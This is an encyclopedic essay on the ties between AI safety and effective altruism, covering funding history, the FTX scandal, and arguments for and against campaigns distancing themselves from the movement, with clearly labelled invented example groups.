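# Should AI safety campaigns distance themselves from effective altruism?

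## How AI safety became tied to effective altruism

AI safety is research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and acting on the answer. Many effective altruists give their money to malaria charities and take little interest in AI, and many people who worry about AI have never read any EA literature. But EA provided much of AI safety's early money, staff and arguments. EA's reputation has since suffered, first from the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then from Trump administration officials, who have attacked the movement by name. AI safety campaigners now disagree over what to do about the connection.

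### What effective altruism is

The most careful definition of effective altruism (EA) comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes EA as an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project uses evidence and careful argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and the practical project acts on the results. MacAskill takes "good" to mean wellbeing, at least as a working assumption, and counts everyone's wellbeing equally, wherever they live.

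The definition imposes no duties. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted to leave out any requirement of personal sacrifice, and MacAskill argues that a project without obligations can attract people of almost any moral outlook. As a side effect, it is unclear who belongs to the movement. People may do everything the definition describes without ever using the label, or take the movement's money without caring about its philosophy.

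A standard example of the reasoning compares two ways of helping blind people. Training one guide dog in the United States costs about $40,000. By the figures in Dragicevic's *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022), the same money would pay for operations that cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. A donor who cares equally about blindness in every country would clearly choose the operations. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up in 2007, makes similar calculations. In 2021 it estimated that malaria nets save a life for about $5,500 and vitamin A supplements for about $3,500.

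Effective altruism has its philosophical root in a 1972 essay by Peter Singer, who argued that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a child drowning in front of us, we ought to make similar sacrifices for children dying far away. In 2009 MacAskill, Toby Ord and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. A careers service, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011. The two groups wanted a joint charity so that they could employ staff, and on 3 December 2011 seventeen people voted on its name and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, nobody intended the charity to have a public presence, but the name caught on.

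Effective altruism's three big causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Richard Chappell, a philosopher and proponent of EA, told the news agency AFP in October 2026 that the last of these was "the most controversial one". The movement is small despite the attention it gets. A 2019 estimate put it at about 2,300 highly engaged members and no more than 10,000 people in all.

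### How AI risk became a priority

Concern about AI came to effective altruism from groups that existed before the movement's name was put to a vote. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, initially to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the institute changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligent system might do great harm to humanity or even wipe it out. An online community, the rationalists, grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. Its members met on blogs such as LessWrong to study how to reason better, and they relied heavily on probability and cared little about politeness. In Oxford, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute worked on threats to human survival and exchanged ideas with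 the same people.

EA added a way of ranking causes. Its grantmakers ask how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much extra money or work would help. A charity for the blind never has to ask whether blindness is the right problem to work on, but effective altruists compare problems and so have to consider some that look strange. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* described the movement's largest AI funder as coming to AI security by the same logic that had earlier led it to malaria and parasitic worms.

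Longtermism, the view that effects on people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, raised the score for importance. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that so many people could one day exist that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) ahead of nearly everything else. Suppose that a trillion people will live if humanity survives this century. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives in expectation. Saving a million lives with malaria nets would cost $5.5 billion at GiveWell's 2021 figure, so any project that achieved the same reduction in risk for less would save more lives per dollar in expectation.

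These calculations depend entirely on inputs that nobody knows. The Economist made this objection in an October 2026 leader, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, which Hindustan Times carried. It argued that the margins of error are enormous and that, in crude arithmetic, even a small chance of extinction far outweighs the needs of people alive today.

Effective altruists came to AI largely out of concern for the far future, but the case for worrying about AI does not have to rest on longtermism. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI, comparable in its effects to the industrial revolution, at 10 per cent or more within twenty years. He also reported that the leading people at MIRI and in Oxford expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent, and did not usually rest their case on tiny ones. If the odds of catastrophe are anywhere near that,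 the interests of people already living are reason enough to act.

Karnofsky's change of mind did more than any philosophical argument to tie AI safety to effective altruism. He first met Yudkowsky's circle in 2007 and for years thought its case was weak. He later explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He expected future AI to be a tool that people consult, whereas MIRI seemed to assume an agent with its own goals. He also thought MIRI's staff had an unrealistic picture of their abilities. Above all, hardly any computer scientists endorsed the argument, and he assumed they had good objections that they weren't bothering to state.

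Karnofsky abandoned that last inference between 2013 and 2015. He moved to San Francisco, talked to people who worked in machine learning, and came to suspect that their colleagues had no particular objection to the argument. Many were uninterested or feared looking unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length statement of the argument. Karnofsky had expected experts to ignore or pan it, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem in aligning a machine's objectives with human values, and the published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that the people who had thought hardest about the question were mostly in or near EA.

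The same evidence raised Karnofsky's opinion of both AI safety and the effective altruism community. He resolved to give more weight to arguments popular among effective altruists and to fund the movement's growth. In May 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had grown out of GiveWell's partnership with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He noted that most of the organisations then working on the risks had connections to effective altruism.

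He also admitted that he might be in an "echo chamber". As a partial check, his team asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not already know well, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than expected. This is only modest reassurance, because a few well-known researchers the team suspected of scepticism had declined to talk.

Ordinary members of the movement shifted towards AI and the long-term future more gradually. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty and 54 per cent supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk (they could choose several). By 2019, 22 per cent said they had switched to the long-term future or existential risk from another cause since joining. MacAskill cautions that the 2017 round of this survey was open to anyone who wished to answer, so such figures are a rough guide.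 Longtermism and existential risk also received about a third of EA funding in 2022.

### Money, people and ideas

Open Philanthropy quickly became the main grantmaker in the field. Campos and Schiff put its grants for AI safety at $330 million by 2023. The money paid to train young researchers, run fellowships and conferences, support academics, keep MIRI and Bostrom's institute going, and start many new organisations. In 2017, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, then a young non-profit. People in the field still argue about the OpenAI grant. Critics say it helped speed up the technology they fear. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave safety advocates some say in how the company behaved.

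Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, was another early donor. He gave a keynote speech at the first EA summit in 2013, and in 2017 he funded the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on threats to humanity's survival. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, later paid for work on the long-term future, including AI, through the FTX Future Fund. But AI safety was never wholly EA's creation, and some of its donors had looser ties to the movement or none. Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor in its early years, and Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

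Staff came to AI safety by a similar route. In its first years the movement encouraged "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job in finance or technology and donating much of the salary. From about 2015 its central organisations played this down, because billionaires had made money plentiful and people with the skills to do the work were scarce. The shortage was greatest in AI safety, where much of the research needs technical training. Career advice steered suitable graduates towards the field, and programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, then trained them.

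Some people in this network went on to build the technology. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both research scientists, attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each led its safety team for a time. Amodei then left to co-found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief competitors, and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Campos and Schiff treat both men as leading figures of the EA wing of AI safety, but Amodei says he is not part of the movement. He was once Karnofsky's roommate, and Karnofsky is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another of Anthropic's founders. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company. Whether these ties make Anthropic an EA company depends on what one counts, a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject.

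The ideas are the hardest connection to trace because many are now widely used. Researchers who have never met an effective altruist use the terms "alignment" and "corrigibility" (roughly, whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off), which MIRI and Bostrom's institute popularized. EA contributed the habit of asking about counterfactual impact, meaning what would have happened without a given grant or employee.

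Effective altruism also contributed a strategy of seeking influence inside companies and government. The effective altruists who entered the field around 2015 tended to think that AI would improve gradually and that its safety problems could be solved. They were also wary of publicity. Karnofsky feared in 2016 that raising the profile of the risks would lead to crude media coverage and premature regulation, and he thought that government regulation of AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or worse.

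There was little public campaigning on AI safety until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the movement took up ordinary activism, often demanding a pause, while others still preferred to work with the companies. The field thus began to need public support while its best-known patron was in disgrace.

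### The FTX collapse

Bankman-Fried had said that he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away. No one else had come close to earning to give on that scale, and effective altruists held him up as a success. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. His foundation shut down, and organisations that had counted on its grants had to seek other funding or cut back. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

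A charity can usually survive the discovery that a donor was a crook, but the damage to EA went deeper because Bankman-Fried had followed the movement's own career advice and its leaders had trusted him. MacAskill reportedly put him in touch with Musk. The scandal raised the suspicion that people who aim to maximise the good will excuse theft for a good enough cause. MacAskill had rejected that reasoning three months before the collapse in his book *What We Owe the Future*, where he wrote that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. This is a fair answer on doctrine, but it doesn't address the complaint about judgement, which was that people who prided themselves on careful reasoning had missed what should have been obvious.

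The tone of press coverage also changed. The New Yorker had run a favourable profile of MacAskill in August 2022, but in February 2023 Time published allegations of sexual harassment and abuse within the EA community. Organisations that had never taken money from FTX but had used the EA label now had to decide whether to keep it.

### What distancing can mean

Campaigners often mean different things by "distancing". A group can change what it calls itself, whose money it takes, which premises it argues from, or how it answers questions about EA. The four groups below are invented.

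Brookfield Parents on AI distances itself from effective altruism (EA) only in name. The words "effective altruism" appear nowhere on its website or placards, but its founders met at an EA conference, an EA foundation pays its rent, and its speeches are about extinction. If a reporter asks who funds the group, the director answers truthfully.

Northgate Effective Altruists, a student society, distances itself from effective altruism only in funding. Its banner carries the EA label, and its members quote longtermist books to passers-by. But it takes no money from EA's donors or foundations and is funded by a small grant from the students' union, because its members do not want anyone to think a billionaire bought their opinions.

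Distance *in ideas* means arguing from premises that do not depend on EA's moral outlook or its strategy for AI. Nurses for Machine Safety, for example, accepts a grant from the same foundation as the Brookfield parents and describes itself in its leaflets as part of the EA movement. But it argues that a nurse must be able to overrule a machine and that somebody must answer in court when a patient dies. It doesn't appeal to future generations or expected value, so a person who thinks EA is nonsense could still accept its whole case.

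The chair of Citizens' Brake practises *disavowal*, which means publicly denying a tie to EA or disparaging the movement. Her group shares a funder with the Brookfield parents and gives much the same speeches, but she tells a radio interviewer that it has nothing to do with effective altruists, whom she calls cranks. Disavowal includes distance in name, since a group can't deny a tie to EA while campaigning under its name. It also goes further, because a denial is a factual claim that a journalist can check. Her denial is false, though it would be true coming from a group with no EA money, staff or ideas. Amodei's remark that he is not part of EA is harder to classify, because it denies only membership, which he can define for himself, and his family and work ties remain.

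Supporters of distance want AI safety campaigns to drop the EA label, and in some cases EA's funding and intellectual premises too, so that the public can judge the case for AI safety without first judging the movement. Supporters of open association want people with EA connections to state them plainly and to defend the movement where they think it is right. Others would fully disclose their funders and affiliations but campaign under a separate name that people outside EA can also use.

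## The case for distance

People advise AI safety campaigns to keep away from effective altruism for two separate reasons. Some think the movement's name puts off people whom AI safety needs to persuade. Others think the movement is too close to the AI companies for a campaign against those companies to rely on it. A campaigner can easily believe one without the other, and the two problems have different remedies.

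### Reputation and reach

Tom Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, suggested that EA and AI safety should grow separately. He wanted AI safety to grow among people who already work on AI and machine learning, and EA to grow in its other causes and as a general movement for doing good. Ideally, he thought, EA would have the same relationship with AI safety that it already has with global health and animal welfare. Barnes described his view as rough speculation and gave few reasons for it, but readers on the EA Forum supplied some.

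One reader pointed out that EA plays a small part in global health. By the figures in the comments on Barnes's post, the movement spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, equal to about 0.6 per cent of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health alone. A health minister who hands out mosquito nets doesn't need an opinion of effective altruists, and has probably never heard of them. AI safety, another reader wrote, "grew up inside EA", so people who come across the field often come across the movement at the same time.

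Other people never find AI safety because they don't think to look for it in a movement about altruism. One reader met someone at EA's London conference in 2023 who had not known that it covered AI until somebody suggested going. Several readers wanted distance for EA's sake because they feared that AI would crowd out its other causes. A global health worker asked the organisers of a conference in Boston whether it was worth attending, and learned that about 10 per cent of the participants would be interested in global health.

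A broader argument for distance concerns acceptance. Suppose an engineer who builds warehouse robots reads about a new test for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. If it looks to her like ordinary engineering, she may try it. If she takes it for the hobby of a philosophical movement whose most famous donor is in prison, she may never get to the second page, although the donor had nothing to do with the test. Officials who write safety rules and voters who choose between candidates may react in the same way. Set out in full, the argument runs:

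1. Safety measures work only if engineers, officials and voters accept them. (Empirical.)
2. Most of these people do not share EA's outlook. (Empirical.)
3. If they regard AI safety as an EA project, they will judge it partly by what they think of EA, scandals included. (Empirical.)
4. Judging it in that way will turn more of them against AI safety than it wins over. (Empirical.)
5. Distance from EA would change how they regard the field, and the gain would outweigh any loss of money and staff. (Mostly empirical, though it involves weighing unlike things.)
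6. Campaigns ought to do what honestly wins acceptance for good safety measures. (A value judgement.)

Therefore AI safety campaigns should distance themselves from EA.

Few people would deny that most voters are not effective altruists, or that campaigns should try to win acceptance for good measures. Safety laws need wide acceptance, as do techniques that thousands of firms would have to use. Wide acceptance matters less for research at the few companies that build the most powerful models, where a few dozen people can adopt a technique and some of them know EA well. The main uncertainty is whether the link with EA puts people off, and whether distance would win them back.

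*AI safety field building vs EA CB*, written in 2023 by an organiser who had run both AI safety and EA student groups, reported that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar amounts of publicity. About two dozen students with strong results in international competitions or serious research experience took part in the AI safety activities, but very few such students took part in the EA ones. Graduate students and professors were also easier to interest in AI safety than in EA. The organiser believed that the gap was slightly smaller at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

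These figures are a good reason to advertise an AI course as an AI course, but they are weaker evidence that the words "effective altruism" repel people. A student who is good at computer science would presumably choose a course on AI over one on doing good even if nobody had ever criticised EA. ChatGPT also came out during that academic year, which may have increased interest in AI. A fairer test would advertise the same AI course with and without the EA label. The organiser thought the scandals had damaged EA's reputation, but was surprised by how little they mattered to top students, most of whom saw the FTX crash as a story about cryptocurrency.

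Applications also measure only early interest, and the organiser admitted that AI safety groups were too new to show whether it lasts. Many of the people likely to contribute most had come to EA before moving to AI, and might have ignored a group that was only about AI. *Why EA community building* similarly argues for having both kinds of group, because they attract different people and one kind might disappear if all the best organisers chose the other. Having both is compatible with Barnes's proposal, since two groups on the same campus can have different names and members.

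Academics provide clearer evidence of distrust. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer has little reason to be hostile to EA, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Yet it described a small world in which EA donors dominate the funding and researchers often live with, work with and date one another.

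But the academics complain mostly about how safety researchers work. Many of these researchers publish on LessWrong and skip peer review. According to Krueger, they tend to say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or that they are too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to safety research keep rediscovering published methods. An institute that stopped mentioning EA but kept working this way would annoy the same professors, and submitting papers for peer review would help it more.

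The field has also grown quickly while associated with effective altruism. Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme for new researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Over roughly the same period, Coefficient Giving was the field's best-known funder and gave it more than $205 million. The field might have grown faster with a different funder, but there is no way to check.

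Some campaigners doubt that respectability is worth so much effort. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) described his experience at ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and that he should stick to current issues. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 have supported its campaign. Alfour thinks most politicians need information more than persuasion, because they have never heard of the danger.

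If MPs will sign a warning about extinction after a cold email, the strangeness of the idea can't be a very high barrier. A commenter under Alfour's post was unimpressed by the signatures, and a politician does give up little by signing a statement. ControlAI also doesn't campaign under the EA name, so its success doesn't show whether that name would be a higher barrier with the same lawmakers.

### Closeness to the AI companies

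Holly Elmore argues that EA's work on AI safety has become "a talent program for Anthropic", an objection that would stand even if everyone admired the movement. Elmore came to the subject through EA and runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development until it is safe to proceed. She was replying to *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, in which Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, the EA careers service, argued in September 2025 that AI needs more people who think as effective altruists do.

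Elmore's argument starts with the career advice EA gives people who worry about AI, which is to do technical research or seek influence inside the industry. Companies own the most advanced models, so researchers who study them either join a company or depend on one for access. Those who join acquire shares, status and friends, and some start to hope that their employer will win. Younger effective altruists admire them and want similar jobs. As a result, she thinks, a movement that prided itself on doing whatever helps most no longer seriously considers whether to stop the companies.

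Elmore gave more of the history in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Early on, she had asked people in EA why they did not talk to the public about AI. They told her that the idea sounded weird and would make the community look bad, so it was better to solve the problem themselves. After ChatGPT came out, polls showed that most American adults favoured a six-month pause, and she expected her friends to take the opportunity, but few did. This fits with the fear of publicity Karnofsky expressed in 2016, although he gave different reasons.

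Elmore also told Shapira that many people who used to deny any connection to Anthropic now work there. Former EA funders who have joined the company include Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, after writing that such companies' technology had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "Sellout" and, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, dismissed his long explanation as "grade A cope".

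In her reply to Koehler, Elmore said she wanted EA to return to its roots before it tried to grow, and that she had given up waiting for this. She did not tell other campaigners to leave EA, but she left it herself, and her reasons apply to any campaign that wants governments to restrain AI companies. Such a campaign will sometimes have to attack Anthropic, which will be hard if the campaign's staff have friends there and hope to work there one day.

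Other critics have noticed the same drift. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, says that Dario Amodei once wanted Anthropic to build models close to the best available, because safety researchers needed them, without racing ahead of competitors or stirring up excitement. By February 2026 Anthropic was worth $380 billion and had dropped from its safety policy what many effective altruists had understood as a promise to pause if the risks became too great.

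A commenter under *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* accused some people in EA of making excuses for AI companies because they profit from the companies or have trained to work at them. The commenter asked readers to imagine the same behaviour in virology. Few effective altruists start virology companies to contain dangerous viruses better than their competitors do. The comparison is awkward for EA because it also considers engineered pandemics a major threat.

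Defenders of Anthropic would answer that other companies were going to build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among the builders. Elmore calls this "the Anthropic defense" and objects that the people who use it can imagine whatever alternative history suits them. EA taught its members to ask what would have happened without them, which is usually a sensible question, and a convenient answer may be true. But nobody can test what would have happened without Anthropic, and someone who owns shares in the company is badly placed to judge.

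The same ties extend to organisations whose job is to check the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from AI companies, and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. They may well be right, but Elmore's worry would still apply, because honest people also tend to give their friends the benefit of the doubt.

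Some complaints about timidity in AI safety aren't specifically about EA. Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour wrote that they had discussed a pause with many people, and that too many agreed it would be great if progress stopped, then said "but". Their list included investors, business contacts and politicians as well as members of the AI safety community, so EA can hardly be to blame for all of them.

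Ben West, who has worked on several AI safety projects, gave the best answer to Elmore. He wrote under Koehler's post that he too was often annoyed when effective altruists chose the pay and comfort of the leading companies over work he considered more useful. But in his experience they also did far more than their share of the unglamorous work. He guessed that they made up less than 25 per cent of the companies' trust and safety teams, but more than 80 per cent of the people on the scrappiest projects he had worked on.

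West's figures are one person's impressions, and they could be accurate without refuting Elmore. Suppose a company's trust and safety department has 500 staff, including 100 effective altruists, and a few tiny campaigns have 24 staff between them, including 20 effective altruists. The shares are 20 per cent and 83 per cent, as West guessed, yet five out of six of these effective altruists work for the company. West was describing who does the scrappy work, while Elmore was describing where effective altruists go. She told him that her experience was no different from his, and that her concern was the overall effect of training people for research that in practice leads to the companies.

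His answer shows what a campaign might lose by distancing itself. If most of the people willing to do poorly paid, obscure work on AI safety are effective altruists, a campaign that treats the whole movement as compromised will turn away many of its most likely recruits.

There is also some evidence that staff with a salary and shares in an AI company can still oppose its plans. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to *Meet effective altruism's new kingmakers* (2026) in Pirate Wires, a publication hostile to EA. Elmore could reply that the signatories kept building the technology in the meantime, and that asking the government to stop them is easier than stopping on their own.

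### What a new name would not change

If the problem is closeness to the AI companies, dropping the EA label doesn't solve it. Brookfield Parents on AI, the hypothetical group that never mentions EA but lets an EA foundation pay its rent, would still depend on that foundation. If the foundation disliked a protest outside Anthropic's offices, the parents would have to choose between the protest and the rent money. Dropping the label might even make things worse, because outsiders would find it harder to see why the group went easy on one company.

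Financial distance would help more, and the need for it may grow. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, and Pirate Wires estimates that the shares pledged to philanthropy would be worth well over $100 billion at recent valuations. Only part of this money will go to EA causes, but a campaign that depends on it will have a stake in the success of the companies it wants to restrain, even if no donor asks for anything.

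Elmore also wants campaigns to distance themselves from EA's ideas, mainly its strategy for AI. She still holds to its morality, and speaks fondly of an earlier EA whose members did what was right even when it was "scrappy and unglamorous". But she rejects the belief that the way to make AI safe is to work alongside the people building it. A campaign could refuse every EA grant and still hold that belief, and it would then spend its own money training people for jobs at Anthropic. Elmore judges programmes by where their recruits end up. In a comment on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, she approved of Horizon, a fellowship that places people in government, and added that "recruiting for Anthropic is bad".

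A campaign would struggle to follow both arguments for distance at once. If it wants engineers to accept safety measures, it needs to be on good terms with them, including those at AI companies. Elmore told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." An engineer who hears this from a campaigner is unlikely to ask for advice on safety testing. A group can lobby for a treaty without her goodwill, but it needs that goodwill to persuade her to change how she tests her models.

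Leaving EA is an imprecise way to avoid AI companies' influence. A campaign would do better to ask donors what they own than whether they are effective altruists. An effective altruist who made a fortune in property may have no stake in AI, and an investor outside the movement may own a good deal of OpenAI.

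## The case for acknowledging the link

Some people think AI safety campaigns should be open about their connection to effective altruism (EA), but they disagree about how much openness is enough. The stronger view is that the field should stay visibly connected to EA, send newcomers to its conferences and teach its ideas. The weaker view is that campaigners should tell the truth about their funders and history, but may otherwise use any name they like. Only people who take the stronger view have to show that EA is good for AI safety.

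### Why AI safety might still need EA

Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, made the fullest case for the stronger view in the memo that provoked Elmore's remark about Anthropic. She wrote it for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who help run the movement. The memo covers more than AI safety in the usual sense. Besides keeping AI systems under control, Koehler wants to stop people from using AI to seize power, and to work out how we should treat AI systems if they matter morally.

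Koehler begins with how little anyone knows about which projects will help. She compares the effort to a start-up still trying out products, rather than a factory that needs only more money and staff. People who join have to keep asking whether the plan still makes sense, and more often if AI progress speeds up. One objection is that the field has settled on some plans by now. Koehler partly agrees, citing controls on computer chips, but replies that the danger of AI-assisted power grabs came up only recently and that researchers are still working out exactly what the problem is.

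Koehler also thinks the work calls for explicit moral reasoning. The AI industry offers plenty of money and status to people who do the wrong thing, and a moral community can help its members resist by admiring them for something else. She grants that people can often be good without talking about morality when they have enough experience to go on. A bank clerk who finds a wallet knows what to do without a theory of property, but an official deciding whether a company may delete an AI system that begs it not to has no such experience to rely on.

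Koehler thinks EA meets both needs at least fairly well. Its aim of doing good effectively is so abstract that members can always reopen the question of how to pursue it. Members have also come up with unusual moral ideas, including earning to give, longtermism and concern for the welfare of invertebrates. She admits that trends, politics and money distract effective altruists too, but thinks their moral aims make them better able to resist these distractions.

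Koehler then compares EA with three alternatives, though she does not claim to know any of them deeply. The rationalists think flexibly, but they care more about reasoning well than about doing good. Professional AI safety researchers and policy staff outside EA prefer concrete action to going back to first principles, and like to present their proposals as common sense. The School for Moral Ambition, a young movement associated with the writer Rutger Bregman, is openly moral but does not concentrate on AI. A new movement designed for the purpose might be better than all of these, but she expects building one would take a long time and probably fail.

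Eli Rose, who funds recruitment and training for both AI safety and EA at Open Philanthropy, supported her in a comment. When Rose started in 2020, there were few concrete proposals for averting an AI catastrophe, and EA seemed necessary to get people thinking about the subject. Rose welcomes the field's growth since then but thinks it still needs EA's way of thinking, because it is very unlikely that people have already found every consideration and every kind of work that will matter before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. Rose also believes that effective altruists still outperform others in the field, for instance at founding new research programmes.

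Rose's argument shows that AI safety needs open-minded people, but not that effective altruists are open-minded about the questions that matter most. Elmore replied to Koehler that effective altruists have already made up their minds about the AI companies. David Manheim, another commenter, shared Elmore's worry that friendships within the community make those companies harder to oppose.

### Whether the name matters

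Even if AI safety needs EA's habits of mind, it may be able to adopt them without EA's name. Koehler herself says it would be reasonable to build more moral reasoning and flexibility into the professional AI safety field.

Caleb Parikh made the same difficulty clearer while trying to help her. He listed thirteen influential people in the field, including Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, and said that nearly everyone he would put in the top tier held values typical of EA. These include altruism, a willingness to take strange ideas seriously, and "scope sensitivity", which means caring more about problems that affect more people. He added that some people on his list would not call themselves effective altruists, but that this hardly mattered. If he is right, people can hold these values and work in the field without identifying with EA.

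Parikh's evidence for the values also has a weakness. A commenter called David T pointed out that EA organisations decide which small areas of AI safety are most important, then encourage effective altruists to work in them, so we would expect Parikh to find many effective altruists there. Researchers who study cultural bias in AI or AI's effect on jobs would probably not make his list, however good they were.

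One participant in the meeting's discussion of Koehler's memo suggested a better argument for the name. This person doubted that EA's materials teach anyone very much, and thought they mostly bring together people who already like such ideas, who then learn quickly from one another. That does require a name, since people can't look for a community they have no word for. But a careers service or student society can use the name for this purpose while a campaign for an AI law leaves it off the leaflets.

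Noah Birnbaum argued that an EA background is also evidence of good motives. AI safety now offers status and perhaps future power, so some people will join for those reasons, possibly without realising it. Somebody who gave to malaria charities for years before moving to AI safety has at least shown some concern for other people. This evidence is more useful to employers assessing applicants than to voters, who can't easily check it, and it will stop being useful to employers if ambitious people start joining EA to get jobs in AI.

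### MacAskill on caring about the brand

MacAskill wrote a memo for the same meeting and published it in October 2025 as *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. He had noticed that some people working on AI safety saw EA as a legacy movement that had spotted the importance of AI about ten years early and could now fade away. Others wanted EA to go back to poverty, animals and effective giving.

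MacAskill wants EA to help society through the arrival of AGI, partly by working on problems that AI safety groups mostly leave alone, such as the rights of AI systems, coups carried out with AI, mass persuasion and the governance of space. These subjects have few jobs or training programmes, while a technical safety researcher can start on about $1 million a year, including shares. He thinks the neglected subjects suit people who change their minds quickly and don't mind working on something odd. Like Koehler, he concedes that nobody would design EA for this purpose, but he calls it "the closest we've got".

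MacAskill also wants experienced effective altruists to admit that they are part of the movement. In 2022 Claire Zabel advised people who recruit for work on existential risk to talk more about the risk itself and less about EA and longtermism. MacAskill thinks this may have been good advice then, but that the FTX collapse and the boom in AI led people to take it much too far. People at the core of the movement developed what he calls a "PR mentality" and began to consider whether a statement was good for the brand before considering whether it was true or important. He thinks this did little for the brand. Online discussion declined, and more people concluded that EA was finished.

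MacAskill's main argument for speaking freely is that effective altruists will be controversial whatever they do, so one more controversy would do them little harm. The left dislikes their billionaires, the right dislikes the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, and the technology industry has not forgiven them for the attempt to fire Sam Altman from OpenAI.

This is a good argument for someone already known as an effective altruist. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued much the same in April 2025, writing in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he was still an effective altruist and not merely "EA adjacent". He condemned the FTX fraud and said it had no bearing on whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good. But the argument doesn't apply to a campaign that has no enemies yet. If Brookfield Parents on AI, the invented group with an EA funder, put the movement's name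 on its placards, it would be drawn into quarrels about billionaires and Altman that it could have avoided.

### Effective altruists who work on other causes

MacAskill would like about half of EA's public online debate to be about the transition to a world with AGI. Many effective altruists who work on poverty or animals already feel that AI has crowded them out. One of them, commenting on a 2026 essay by Matt Reardon, agreed that AI might well be the most important issue of our time, but had built a career in another field, partly on EA's advice, and did not plan to start again. This commenter found EA conferences less useful than before because the other participants could rarely help and sometimes looked down on work outside AI. Another commenter no longer sends people to 80,000 Hours for general career advice because it now focuses on AI.

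The complaint is less convincing about money. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it had planned to give through GiveWell for 2026. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had received much more money than AI for many years, and that it would be false to equate EA with AI safety. People who work on other causes seem to be losing attention, advice and company more than grants, although individual researchers may find fewer fellowships to apply for.

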